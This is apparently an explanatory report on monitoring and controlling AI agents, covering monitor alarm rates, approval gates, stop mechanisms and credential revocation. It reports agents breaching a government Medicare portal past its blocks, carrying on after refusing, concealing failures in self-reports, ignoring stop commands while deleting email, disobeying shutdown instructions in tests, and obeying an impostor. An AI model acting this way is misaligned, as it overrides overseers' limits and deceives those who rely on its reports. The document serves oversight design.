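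Some of the violations may not have been real either. The rules detect that the agent sent an email after reading sensitive data, but not whether it removed the sensitive parts first. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that this may inflate the number of violations. The monitor uses the same rules, so its score partly measures agreement with its own definition of harm. Dhodapkar and Pishori also calculate that every agent will eventually commit a violation if it runs unsupervised forever. This result follows largely from their design, in which the levels of data exposure and tool use can rise but never fall. They advise caution in interpreting it because real agents finish their tasks and stop.

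Even a reliable warning 3.7 steps ahead may not help a person. If each step takes five seconds, the warning comes about 18 seconds ahead, which is too short for a pharmacist to open the patient's record but long enough for the harness to hold the next action.

### One harmful action in 10,000

A monitor's accuracy in a test says little about how many of its alarms will be true in ordinary use, because that depends mostly on how rare harm is. Suppose the treasury agent takes 10,000 actions a day, one of which is harmful. The monitor detects 95% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. On an average day it produces

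false alarms: 9,999 × 0.01 ≈ 100

true alarms: 1 × 0.95 = 0.95

That makes about 101 alarms a day, of which 0.94% are true, so someone who dismissed every alarm without looking would be right 99% of the time. The total is below the benchmark of 150 a day for a plant operator, but that benchmark is for alarms worth answering. Two more agents with the same monitor would raise the total above 300.

Better detection would hardly change the proportion, because a monitor that caught every harmful action would still raise about 100 false alarms for each true one. For half the alarms to be true, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one harmless action in 10,500, instead of one in 100.

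The same arithmetic applies to SafetyDrift. More than half of its test runs contained a violation, so 36 of its 40 alarms were correct. At the test's average of 8.3 steps per task, 10,000 actions a day make up about 1,200 tasks. If one of those tasks is harmful, a false-alarm rate of 11.8% produces more than 140 false alarms a day, and fewer than 1% of all alarms are true. This estimate assumes the false-alarm rate would be the same in an ordinary workplace, which nobody has tested.

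### Fewer alarms, or alarms that can wait

The company could reserve alarms for the actions that can do the most damage and log the rest for a daily review. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 actions are large or irreversible payments, and these include 80% of the harmful actions. The monitor now raises fewer than two alarms a day, and 43% of them are true. But it catches only 76% of harmful actions (0.80 × 0.95) as they happen, and staff have to find the others later.

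A second monitor could check everything the first one flags. If it is equally accurate and its mistakes are independent of the first one's, both will flag only one harmless action in 10,000, but the combined detection rate falls to 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%. Real monitors are unlikely to be that independent. Two language models may both flag the same unusual but legitimate invoices, in which case the second would remove few of the first one's false alarms.

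| Arrangement | Alarms a day | Share that are true | Harmful actions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor on all 10,000 actions | About 101 | 0.9% | 95% |
| Alarms only for the 100 riskiest actions | About 1.8 | 43% | 76% |
| Two fully independent monitors | About 1.9 | 47% | 90% |

An automatic hold doesn't reduce the number of alarms, but it removes the urgency. The harness holds each flagged payment until someone checks it, so none goes out while the accountant is away. At three minutes each, checking 101 held payments would take about five hours of staff time a day. That is expensive, but ranking the payments by risk would reduce the time needed, and most suppliers can wait until the afternoon to be paid.

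Holds work less well in a hospital. Delaying an urgent antibiotic can do more harm than the error the hold was meant to prevent, and about 99% of the held orders would be correct. The hospital could hold orders that can safely wait and send the ward pharmacist a high-priority alarm for urgent ones. The plant agent's operator could hold a new setting while the controller keeps the old one, as long as the old one is still safe.

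### The agent's own reports

Agents sometimes report problems themselves, for example by noting that two records disagree about a patient's allergies. These reports require almost no extra resources and can be more specific than anything an outside monitor could produce. Staff should act on them, but they shouldn't assume that nothing is wrong when an agent reports no problems.

An agent's mistake often carries over into its report on its own work. If a treasury agent misreads $1,500 as $15,000, it will probably also report that it paid the invoice correctly. Rabanser and colleagues found that, on one benchmark, even recent models are poor at telling their successes from their failures. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents gave reasons that didn't match what had driven their actions, or wrote reports that concealed failures.

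An agent's statements about what it will do are also unreliable. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) describes tests of malicious requests in which several models first refused in writing, then later took exploratory steps or made actual changes. It suggests this happened because the harness treated the refusal as ordinary text, so the agent kept planning. A harness could instead end the task and alert a person at the first refusal, but evidence that the agent is working properly would still have to come from something other than its own statements.

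### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into a government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent, an internal model without the usual safeguards, was tasked with researching spending on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses emails and text messages released to parliament to reconstruct what followed.

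| Date (Australian Eastern Standard Time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4–5am | The agent gains access | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September, 2.42am | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September, 2.12pm | The agency's staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September, 6pm | The agency takes the portal offline | 88 |
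| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 92 |

The longest delay was in noticing the breach. OpenAI had records of the agent's actions but found the breach only because it reviewed past activity after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July. The agent had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the portal's blocks were clearly telling it "no", as quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. An alarm on repeated refusals might have caught the breach that morning. OpenAI claims its current monitoring would have detected the activity and paged staff for urgent review, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026).

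Another 29 days passed between the internal record and the email. OpenAI attributed the gap to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The email was still wrong or incomplete about credentials. It reported no evidence that the model had accessed them, but the company's later statement lists them among the things the model retrieved. OpenAI apologises in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and admits that it should have handled its response better.

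The warning then sat unread for almost 36 hours because OpenAI had sent it to a mailbox for tips from the public that staff checked once a day. The agency needed four more days to confirm the vulnerability and shut the portal. European trading firms have to test their emergency contacts to prevent warnings from going unread. Hugging Face fared better in July because it didn't depend on a notification. It detected and stopped the intrusion itself before it knew where the attack came from, as Perez notes.

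The delay seems to have done little damage, since the portal held aggregate statistics and investigators found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. If the error had been a wrong intravenous dose, even the 36 hours would have been far too long.

In November, Albanese said his government would require AI companies to report such incidents immediately, according to CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website*. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) reports that the review behind that promise recommends only that officials consider time limits for reporting, and sets no rule or start date.

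## Human approval and takeover

A person can step in before an agent acts, while it is working, or after it has finished. Stepping in early prevents more harm but takes more of the person's time, and people who check the same kind of request all day tend to stop checking properly.

### Before, during and after

An approval gate holds an action until a person consents, an arrangement often called "human in the loop". Under supervision, or "human on the loop", the agent acts without asking while a person watches and can interrupt it or take over. In a review, a person checks work the agent has already done.

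| | Approval before each action | Supervision | Review afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the person sees | The proposed order, setting or payment, and perhaps the agent's reason | A running log or a screen of readings, usually in summary | The whole record, and often the result |
| How long they have | As long as the action can safely wait | Whatever is left of the process safety time once they notice a problem | Hours or days |
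| What they can still change | Everything, because nothing has happened yet | Later actions, but not completed ones | Records, refunds and the agent's future permissions |

A company can combine these methods. The treasury agent might need approval for a first payment to a new account but pay known suppliers under supervision, and an accountant might review all the payments each evening.

Some agents ask for approval of a whole plan instead of each step. This is quicker, but the person sees only the plan, not the requests the agent will send. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. Plan approval is safer if the harness refuses any request that isn't in the approved plan.

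The person who approves an agent's actions is often its user and wants the job finished. Mitchell and colleagues point out that this person has to judge each step as an expert, foresee side effects and keep track of the whole plan while doing their own work. A hospital can avoid part of this problem by having a pharmacist who didn't request the orders approve them.

### How often people catch a dangerous request

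In August 2026, Anthropic published figures on user approvals in Claude Code, its programming agent. Users approved 97% of requests to run a single command but rejected 39% of plans, according to the blog post *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026). The post takes the difference as a sign that people judge plans more carefully. They may, but people also reject plans because they prefer a different approach, which has little to do with safety. Nearly all of the commands may also have been harmless, so the 97% approval rate doesn't prove carelessness.

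In an experiment, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through tasks in isolated environments and, partway through, replaced one routine request with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked it. The share who did was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and 5% when it appeared after more than 50 requests.

As a protective layer, these testers failed on 86.4% of demands, so they reduced the risk by a factor of 1/0.864, or about 1.2. HSE allows a factor of up to 10 for an alarm with a human response. People guarding their own files or patients may take more care than testers with nothing to lose, but even if they caught three times as many dangerous commands, they would still miss nearly 60%. The fall over the session is hard to interpret unless Anthropic chose at random when each tester would meet the dangerous command.

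A classifier, a separate AI model that judges each request, blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic made it the default for new sessions from 14 August. The company was testing its own product, and the 89% doesn't measure how often the classifier blocks harmless commands. The classifier also has no access to facts that nobody has entered into the computer, such as a patient's refusal of a drug that morning. Anthropic still recommends that people check high-risk changes to production systems.

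Anthropic also compared sessions that its safety systems had flagged for further review. Severe unintended harm occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. Users had mostly chosen their own setting, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

By June 2026, 5% of active users had switched off approval requests entirely, and another 43% had written rules so broad that they allowed almost anything. A hospital should therefore prevent reviewers from switching off approval requests or broadening the rules themselves.

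Routine human approval was a problem in hospitals long before AI agents. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine of the 1980s, often paused for minor faults, and its operators pressed the P key many times a day to continue. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* describes how this became a reflex. When software errors set up lethal doses, operators pressed P as usual. Six patients received massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, and three died.

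### Supervisors of reliable machines lose their readiness

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. It can also make people overlook a problem because the machine didn't mention it. The same blog post describes a 1999 flight-simulation experiment by Skitka and colleagues in which people with an automated aid missed 41% of the problems that the aid failed to report, compared with 3% for people without the aid. A pharmacist who relies on the hospital agent to notice drug interactions could likewise miss the ones it overlooks.

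Mitchell and colleagues connect such findings to what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983 called an irony of automation. The more a machine does by itself, the less its operator practices and the less they know about the current situation when something goes wrong. Mitchell and colleagues also describe anchoring, in which people who see an AI system's answer before forming their own are more likely to agree with it. A hospital could counter this by having the pharmacist choose a dose before seeing the agent's, although that takes longer.

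Supervisors may therefore become worse at catching errors as the agent becomes more reliable. If the hospital agent makes 600 order changes a day and one in 100 is seriously wrong, the supervisor will see about six serious errors a day. If one in 10,000 is wrong, the supervisor will see one about every 17 days, and by then will probably expect every order to be correct.

Warnings don't always restore attention. Wang and colleagues describe a Tesla driver who had used Autopilot regularly for months and posted videos praising it. On his last trip, Autopilot was engaged for 37 minutes, and his hands were on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time, despite seven visual and six audible warnings. The car then drove under a lorry crossing the road.

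Anthropic's data on experienced users is more encouraging. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports that, in a February 2026 study of millions of interactions, people who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without approval about 20% of the time, while people with 750 sessions did so more than 40% of the time. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at a rate of about 9% compared with 5% for beginners, according to notes on the study at jc-aiwiki. They may have stopped reading routine requests and learned when to step in.

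They may also have given the agent harder work, which needs more correction. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's text as reproduced by The Greek Courier, adds that Claude Code asks for approval of every action by default, so part of the change may only be people adjusting the settings to their preferences. An interruption rate also doesn't show whether people stepped in before any damage was done. In programming, they can often undo the damage by restoring an earlier version of the code.

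*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) covers more than 11,000 reviews of code written by AI agents. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on individual lines. This suggests that reviewers became less attentive, though the agents' code may also have improved.

Mitchell and colleagues want developers to add deliberate friction at important decisions and displays that help a person catch up on what the agent has been doing. They want employers to rotate supervisors, train them to recognise fatigue, and keep their professional skills in use. These proposals are sensible, but they come from a position paper that doesn't test them on people supervising agents in a hospital or factory.

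### What 695 incidents show about deployment

Wang and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University, studied what people could see, stop and undo when agents failed. They searched two public databases of AI incidents, which held 3,754 records on 17 June 2026, for 98 product names, an "agentic" tag and the words "agent" and "bot" in titles. This produced 979 records. They removed 29 duplicates, then excluded 255 cases that involved no real agent, no actual harm or no breakdown between the agent and the people around it, which left 695.

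They also checked a random sample of 280 records their searches had not selected and found 23 that belonged in the set. At that rate, the searches missed about 230 incidents, or a quarter of all that qualified, but none of the 23 needed a new category.

The researchers sorted the incidents into 12 failure modes, and one incident can involve several. "High autonomy" means the agent led the work while people delegated, approved or watched. In the other cases, a person took part at every step.

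| Failure mode | Incidents | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| **During the work** | | |
| People don't know they are dealing with an AI, or in what role | 88 | 25 |
| People can't tell where information came from | 224 | 40 |
| People can't see what the agent is doing | 38 | 19 |
| People can't easily pause, redirect or limit it | 81 | 36 |
| The agent does more than the user asked | 261 | 91 |
| **When something goes wrong** | | |
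| Nobody notices the error before it spreads | 152 | 38 |
| People see the error but have no time to stop it | 60 | 54 |
| An attempt to stop or take over fails | 42 | 17 |
| Nobody can repair the damage | 42 | 20 |
| **Over time** | | |
| The agent's behaviour drifts | 56 | 13 |
| Permissions extend beyond their original purpose | 44 | 28 |
| People come to depend on the agent | 54 | 5 |

All 12 modes occurred at both levels of autonomy. Wang and colleagues conclude that what people can do about a failure depends heavily on how an organisation deploys the agent, especially on how much the agent completes between human checks. For example, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31. If the same agent had only been able to report what it found, it would have given him a list instead of placing an order.

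The egg case illustrates the point clearly, but the study compared different incidents over ten years, not the same agent under two arrangements. Most of the high-autonomy incidents are recent, so newer products and changing press interest could explain some of the differences. Public databases also contain few failures that companies caught internally. The counts therefore can't show how common each failure is, although it makes sense that 54 of the 60 cases with no time to intervene involved high autonomy.

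The incidents also suggest several ways an approval gate can fail. An agent may skip the gate, or the designers may have left it out for the operation that needed it. At a financial services firm, someone got an agent to export 45,000 customer records by phrasing the request as routine administration. The firm had no approval step before the export and logged it only after the data had left. An agent may also inherit the authority of the person who is supposed to check it, as Kiro did at Amazon.

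Taking over can fail as well. A director at Meta saw an agent called OpenClaw start deleting her email. She repeatedly told it from her phone to stop, but it continued, and it had permanently deleted more than 200 messages by the time she reached her computer and ended the program. Better supervision wouldn't have helped, because she knew what was wrong and tried to stop it at once.

### A stop button that nobody pressed

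Steven McCluskey fell on an escalator at Davis station in Somerville shortly before 5 a.m. on 27 February 2026, and his shirt began tightening around his throat. The emergency stop worked, but riders didn't use it. Perez describes riders passing on the adjacent staircase. Two of them pulled at him briefly and then moved on. The first call for help came after about twenty minutes, and a transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21.

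The two who pulled at him evidently wanted to help, but they didn't use the marked button. Perez also cites research on security footage in which at least one bystander stepped in during nine out of ten public conflicts, so people usually respond to trouble. We can't tell from one death why these riders didn't use the button. They may not have seen it, may not have connected it with what was happening, or may have thought someone else would deal with it.

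If everyone on a ward can stop the hospital's agent but it is nobody's job to do so, each nurse may assume that the pharmacist is watching. The hospital should make one person on every shift responsible for stopping the agent and have that person practise doing it. It should also make clear that nobody will be blamed for a stop that turns out to be unnecessary. An agent's mistake is much harder to recognise than a physical accident, and staff who fear blame will wait until they are certain.

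### One reviewer and 600 order changes

Suppose the hospital agent proposes 600 changes to medication orders in an eight-hour shift, and one pharmacist has to approve them all. Eight hours is 28,800 seconds, so the pharmacist has

28,800 / 600 = 48 seconds

for each change, without a break. That is enough to see that a dose looks normal. It is probably not enough to open the record, check the patient's kidney function and find out why a colleague chose the previous dose.

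If only the 5% of changes that are hardest to reverse need the pharmacist's approval, the pharmacist has 30 to check and 16 minutes for each. The other 570 take effect without prior approval, within hard limits, and someone reviews them later.

Whether this catches more errors depends on how many of the harmful changes fall within the 5%. The share of harmful changes that a gate stops is

s × c

where s is the share that reaches the gate and c is the share of those that the reviewer catches. With approval of everything, s is 1. If the rushed pharmacist does no better than Anthropic's testers, c is 0.136 and the gate stops 13.6% of harmful changes. Suppose that with 16 minutes the pharmacist catches 80%. The selective gate then does better as long as at least 17% of the harmful changes reach it (0.17 × 0.8 = 0.136). If half of them reach it, it stops 40%. But if a rushed pharmacist could actually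 catch half of all errors, the selective gate would need to receive more than 62% of them to be an improvement. Hospitals need to measure c for their own staff, because pharmacists are not software testers.

The choice of the 5% is just as important. The rule for choosing has to account for the effect on the patient. Otherwise, it might class cancelling a blood thinner as easy to undo because staff can quickly restore the order. The harness should apply the rule, because the agent could wrongly describe a dangerous change as routine.

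Sixteen minutes is also the most that the pharmacist can spend, not a comfortable amount. Orders arrive irregularly, so some have to wait while the pharmacist deals with another. If they arrive at random and each check takes s minutes, the average wait before a check begins is

ρs / (2(1 − ρ))

where ρ is the share of the shift that the pharmacist spends checking. With eight-minute checks, ρ is 8/16, or 0.5, and the average wait is 4 minutes. With twelve-minute checks, ρ is 0.75 and the wait is 18 minutes. An urgent antibiotic might then take half an hour to get through the gate, so urgent orders need to go to the front of the queue or to a second reviewer.

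The hospital can test the pharmacist's approval step much as engineers proof-test a cut-out. From time to time, it adds a plainly wrong order for an invented patient and records whether the pharmacist rejects it. The harness keeps the order from reaching the pharmacy even if the pharmacist approves it. By the 3/n rule, 30 such orders without a miss would give 95% confidence that the pharmacist misses fewer than 10% of them, which matches a risk reduction factor of 10. The test orders have to resemble real ones, or the pharmacist will learn to spot the test instead of the error. Regular test orders might also keep the pharmacist alert by making errors less rare.

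### When takeover comes too late

Supervision can work only if the whole response fits within the process safety time. Imagine that an urgent intravenous dose reaches the patient six minutes after the agent orders it. A monitor raises an alarm after 30 seconds, and the pharmacist notices it a minute later. Reading the record and deciding takes three minutes, cancelling the order takes one, and reaching the nurse takes another. The total is

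0.5 + 1 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 6.5 minutes

so the patient has already received the drug. An instant alarm would bring the total down to six minutes, which is still too late. The hospital has to put a gate or a hard limit before the order, or else shorten one of the human steps, for example by having the infusion pump itself accept a cancellation.

Some agents leave far less time for a person to step in. The agent at PocketOS deleted the company's database and backups in about nine seconds, according to Wang and colleagues. Claude Code typically works for 45 seconds before it returns control to the user, according to jc-aiwiki, about five times as long as the deletion took. Instant payments and the overheating steam line also leave too little time for a person to take over.

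Takeover is realistic for slower processes. If a vessel takes an hour to overheat, its operator can spend ten minutes working out what the plant agent has done and still have fifty minutes to cool it. An operator who hasn't run the process by hand for months will need longer. Drills should therefore measure response times unannounced, during normal operation, and the plant should base its limits on the slower results.

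### How much human approval to require

Brown and Yamoah (2026) argue in *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* that human override should be a "non-negotiable structural requirement" for AI systems in sub-Saharan Africa that diagnose or triage patients without a mandatory human check. Patients and clinicians should be able to have a health professional review a system's output before anyone acts on it, they argue, and hospitals should confirm this before buying the system. Their main reason is accountability, since a clinician who endorses a diagnosis is responsible for it, and without that endorsement the patient has nobody to hold to account.

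In one of Brown and Yamoah's cases, clinics in Tanzania use software to look for tuberculosis in chest X-rays because they have too few radiologists. The software can work without a trained reader on site, so requiring a radiologist to approve every result would defeat its purpose. Brown and Yamoah ask only for review at the patient's request. Patients can request a review only if they know that software read the X-ray, so clinics would also have to tell them. Even then, patients whom the software wrongly clears have little reason to ask. Brown and Yamoah present their principles as hypotheses for later research, and don't yet have evidence that this kind of override improves patients' health.

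Financial regulators are more doubtful about human checks. Breeden (2026), deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in her speech *Agents of change* that it was "unlikely to be realistic" to expect a person to check everything that agents do. So far, consumers have mostly used agents for recommendations and made the purchase themselves, but technology and payment companies are working to automate the purchase too. She suggested that finance may need more sophisticated rules on governance and accountability, and asked whether markets need something like a kill switch that could limit or halt trading if faulty AI models caused a crash. Seers (2026), reporting for Reuters, called the speech a potential shift, since the Bank had insisted for years that its existing rules were enough. MPs had criticised that position in January as "wait-and-see", according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England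 explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*.

Breeden ruled out having a person approve every action, and the arithmetic supports her. If the treasury agent takes 10,000 actions a day, approving each one in 48 seconds would take 133 hours, or about 17 people working full shifts. Her position still leaves room for requiring approval of the few actions that matter most. A hospital could do this and also adopt Brown and Yamoah's proposal, because a right to request a review doesn't require anyone to approve everything in advance.

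Supporters of graduated autonomy would start with strict checks and require less human approval as an agent proves reliable. Utah's pilot programme for prescription renewals, which began in January 2026 with software from Doctronic, follows this idea. Doctors were to check the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine, after which the software could renew medicines in that class by itself. Renewals are a sensible place to start because the patient already takes the drug and a doctor has already chosen the dose.

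Still, even if all 250 renewals were correct, the 3/n rule would give 95% confidence only that the error rate is below 1.2%, which is six times the 0.2% limit in the hospital example. A new version of the underlying model would also weaken the evidence, as it would for any agent.

The calculation assumes that the doctors notice every error. If they caught only half, 250 approvals in a row would be consistent with an error rate of up to 2.4%, and if they caught 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, the figure would be about 9%. Careless approval makes an agent look more reliable than it is, and could lead an organisation to remove the approval gate when its reviewers have stopped reading. Before relaxing approval, the organisation should plant errors to find out how many its reviewers catch, and have someone who hasn't seen their decisions recheck a sample of the approved cases.

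## Stopping an agent and revoking its credentials

A person has to stop an agent before taking over from it. Stopping a machine usually means cutting its power, but an agent's work can continue elsewhere after its program has ended. Another agent may be doing part of the task, and a bank may still accept the first agent's credential or have pending payments that the agent already sent.

### How machines and trading firms stop

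ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops on machinery, requires a stop that works at all times and takes priority over everything else the machine is doing. A single action, such as pressing a red button, must be enough to trigger it. The button then stays in, and releasing it must not restart the machine. Manufacturers can't use an emergency stop in place of guards and interlocks, so a blade still needs a cover.

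IEC 60204-1, which covers the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops into three categories. The last column of the table is only an analogy, because the standard doesn't deal with AI agents.

| Category | What happens | Machine example | Rough equivalent for the treasury agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power to the moving parts ends immediately | A fan coasts to a halt | Staff end the program and cut its network connection in the middle of a task |
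| 1 | The machine slows down under control, then the power goes off | A heavy centrifuge brakes | The harness finishes and records the current payment, then staff revoke the credential |
| 2 | The machine slows down under control and the power stays on | A robot arm holds its position between tasks | The agent pauses, but its credential still works |

An emergency stop on a machine has to be category 0 or 1, both of which end with power removed from the machine's actuators. By the same reasoning, pausing a treasury agent is not an emergency stop while its credential remains valid, because the agent may resume or another program may use the credential.

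Under ISO 13850, designers also define each button's span of control, meaning the part of the machinery it stops. Someone beside a production line needs to know whether the button stops the whole line or only one conveyor. An accountant similarly needs to know whether "stop" applies to one task, one agent, or every agent that can make payments.

Article 12 of RTS 6, the EU regulation on algorithmic trading, requires an investment firm to be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, at every trading venue it uses. The firm needs this "kill functionality" because orders stay at the exchange, and may still trade, after the algorithm that sent them has stopped. Cancelling orders doesn't undo completed trades. The firm must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client behind each order. Without that information, it might have to cancel all its orders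 to be sure of cancelling the faulty ones.

### Following a stop through the treasury agent

Suppose an accountant wants to stop the treasury agent. The command first has to reach the harness. If the accountant types "stop" into a chat window, the harness may pass the word to the model as more text, and the model may not act on it.

In February 2026, a Meta director's OpenClaw agent deleted her emails even though she had told it not to act without her approval. She later wrote on X that her inbox was so large that the software compressed the conversation and lost the instruction. Her messages failed to stop the agent, but a control on her phone that ended the program might have worked. Mint's *Dodgy aides* reports that some models have also disobeyed explicit instructions to shut down in tests, which is another reason to have a stop that doesn't depend on the model.

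The harness also has to check who is giving the order. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira et al., 2026) describes two weeks in which twenty researchers tried to find weaknesses in a group of agents. One researcher took the display name of an agent's owner on the chat service Discord. The agent noticed the deception in a channel where it could compare the account with earlier messages, but in a new private channel it accepted the name and complied with an order to shut down.

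An unnecessary stop of the treasury agent usually causes a few late payments at most, but an impostor who can stop the hospital agent can delay patients' treatment. A slow login, however, would also delay a real emergency stop. A reasonable compromise is to let any member of staff stop the agent from an account the harness can verify, and to require more authority for a restart.

Once the harness accepts the order, its program has to end and not restart. Many servers automatically restart a program that has closed, which is useful after a crash but would also restart the agent after a stop. Staff also can't rely on the agent's report that it has finished. AND Magazine's *Throwback Thursday* notes that agents in *Agents of Chaos* reported completing tasks when the computer's state showed otherwise.

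Sub-agents, which carry out parts of a larger task, may run as separate programs. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* gives a hypothetical military example in which an operator withdraws an agent's authority to redirect shipments. The main screen confirms the order, but a sub-agent keeps issuing changes through another service. To prevent this, the harness needs a list of every sub-agent it has started. Each sub-agent's credential should also depend on the main agent's, so that revoking the main agent's credential also revokes those of its sub-agents.

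The accountant then has to revoke every credential the treasury agent can use, probably including separate ones for the bank, the accounting program and email. Saul (2026), who manages Amazon Web Services' incident response team for customers, advises organisations to prepare before anything goes wrong by listing an agent's roles, keys, service accounts and delegation tokens, and by working out what they can isolate without disrupting the rest of the business.

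Revoking a credential may not stop actions the agent has already set up in connected services. If the treasury agent has scheduled a weekly supplier payment in the accounting program, that program will keep paying with its own credential until someone finds the schedule and cancels it.

Finally, Gulf News points out that stopping a payment agent may not cancel an instruction it has already passed to another system, and that staff would have to check whether the payment was pending, complete or still possible to stop. The company would benefit from something like Article 12, with one command that cancels every unreleased payment the agent has submitted.

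This makes seven links: the command, the identity check, the harness, the sub-agents, the credentials, the connected services and the queued work. Protective layers back each other up, but here a failure in any one link can leave something running. If each link fails in 1% of stops, independently of the others, the chance that at least one fails is

1 − 0.99⁷ ≈ 0.068

The stop as a whole would therefore fail about once in 15 attempts, although each link works 99% of the time.

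### Why a disabled account can still make payments

Agents often prove their authority with an access token, a digital record of who holds it, what the holder may do and when the permission expires. A login server issues the token and signs it cryptographically so that any alteration can be detected. A bank's computer, for example, can then check the signature and expiry time without contacting the login server.

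This is fast, and it works between organisations that don't share a login system. But the bank doesn't find out when the company withdraws the agent's access. Suppose the treasury agent receives a one-hour token at 9.15 and an administrator disables its account at 10.00. The login server will issue no more tokens, but the bank will accept the existing one until 10.15.

NIST's *Protecting Tokens and Assertions* (2025), a draft for US federal agencies and their cloud suppliers, acknowledges that organisations can't always revoke such tokens immediately and everywhere. One user may have many valid tokens at different services, and revoking them all can be extremely complicated or technically impossible. Alternatively, each service can check the user's current status with a central server. NIST describes this as typically more secure, because an administrator can end a session centrally, but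 harder to use in large systems or between organisations.

Three methods can shorten the delay.

| Method | How soon the agent loses access | Main drawback | What can still continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-lived tokens | When the current token expires | The agent soon stops working if the login server fails | Anything the current token allows |
| A central check on each call | Usually at the next call | Every call depends on the central server | Requests that a service has already accepted |
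| Network isolation | Within seconds, if staff have prepared it | It also cuts off harmless work | Queued work and programs on other networks |

The right lifetime for a token depends on how much harm its holder can do. NIST generally recommends a maximum of one hour, and less for riskier systems. Kolhe suggests 5 to 60 minutes for agents that control physical equipment, and *Txn-Tokens* (2024), an IETF draft specification, gives an expected lifetime of about five minutes for tokens for individual transactions. If faults begin at random times, a five-minute token will on average remain valid for two and a half minutes after someone disables the agent's account.

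Short-lived tokens help only if the agent can't renew them. Many systems also issue a longer-lived refresh token, which the harness exchanges for new access tokens. If an administrator forgets to revoke it, the agent may still be working hours later. For high-risk applications, NIST suggests tokens that work only once. The treasury agent would then need a new token for every payment, so disabling its account would block the next payment.

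The treasury agent takes 20 actions a minute, so a central check would add only one query every three seconds. But the bank may not offer such a check. In that case, the company can put its own proxy, a program that relays requests, between the agent and the bank. The proxy holds the bank credential and attaches it to each request, so the agent never has it. Staff can then stop the agent's payments by switching off the proxy, even if the bank would accept the token for another 15 minutes.

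Someone has to decide what happens when the central server or the proxy fails. Blocking all payments is the safer default for the treasury agent, because most suppliers can wait. A hospital may need a manual route for urgent orders.

Network isolation is useful when nobody knows which credentials the agent holds. If the agent has found a forgotten key on the company's computers, it can't use that key at the bank once its machine is cut off from the network. But isolating a machine stops only what runs on that machine, so a sub-agent on a different cloud service is unaffected.

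These methods work well together because a central check or proxy stops the agent quickly in the usual case, short-lived tokens limit the damage if that check fails, and isolation keeps the agent from using credentials that nobody has listed.

### 350 actions or 52

Suppose the treasury agent takes 20 actions a minute and develops a fault at 9.57 and 30 seconds. A monitor detects it after 30 seconds, and the accountant takes two minutes to decide to stop the agent. The administrator disables its account at 10.00, when its token has 15 minutes left. The number of actions after the fault begins is

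N = r × (d + c + e)

where r is the number of actions a minute, d is the detection time, c is the time people take to decide, and e is how long the agent keeps its access after that. All three times are in minutes:

20 × (0.5 + 2 + 15) = 350

If the company can revoke the token in five seconds, e is 5/60 of a minute:

20 × (0.5 + 2 + 5/60) ≈ 52

Fast revocation prevents about 298 actions, or 85% of the total. Halving the accountant's decision time would prevent only 20, which is about 6% of the total with the slow token and 39% with the fast one. A company with 15-minute revocation delays should therefore fix those before it spends money on training people to decide faster.

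An automatic stop could prevent the accountant's decision from adding to the delay. The harness would suspend the agent when the alarm sounded, so only about 12 actions would follow the fault, and the accountant would then decide whether to let the agent continue. However, if the monitor raises 101 alarms a day and each takes two minutes to review, the agent would be idle for more than three hours a day. If the company reserves automatic stops for the 100 riskiest actions, which trigger fewer than two alarms a day, the agent would be idle for less than four minutes.

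An hourly spending cap of $100,000 would also limit the loss. If all 350 actions were payments of $1,500, they would total $525,000, but the cap would block them after the first 66, which total $99,000. Fast revocation would stop the agent after 52 payments, or $78,000, and so save only another $21,000. Fast revocation is more useful for actions the cap doesn't cover, such as changing suppliers' bank details.

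Organisations have taken much longer to stop agents in practice. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute noticed unusual data transfers during a test of agents' hacking abilities. It ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour, according to Eurasia Review. The institute found no resulting harm outside the test, but an agent taking 20 actions a minute could take 1,200 in an hour.

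Gulf News reports that, for its most severe alerts, OpenAI pauses the activity unless responders establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Pausing by default is sensible because an unanswered alert leads to a stop. But if the treasury agent kept running while responders investigated, it could take another 600 actions. Participants in a NIST workshop on AI incidents warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can respond, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

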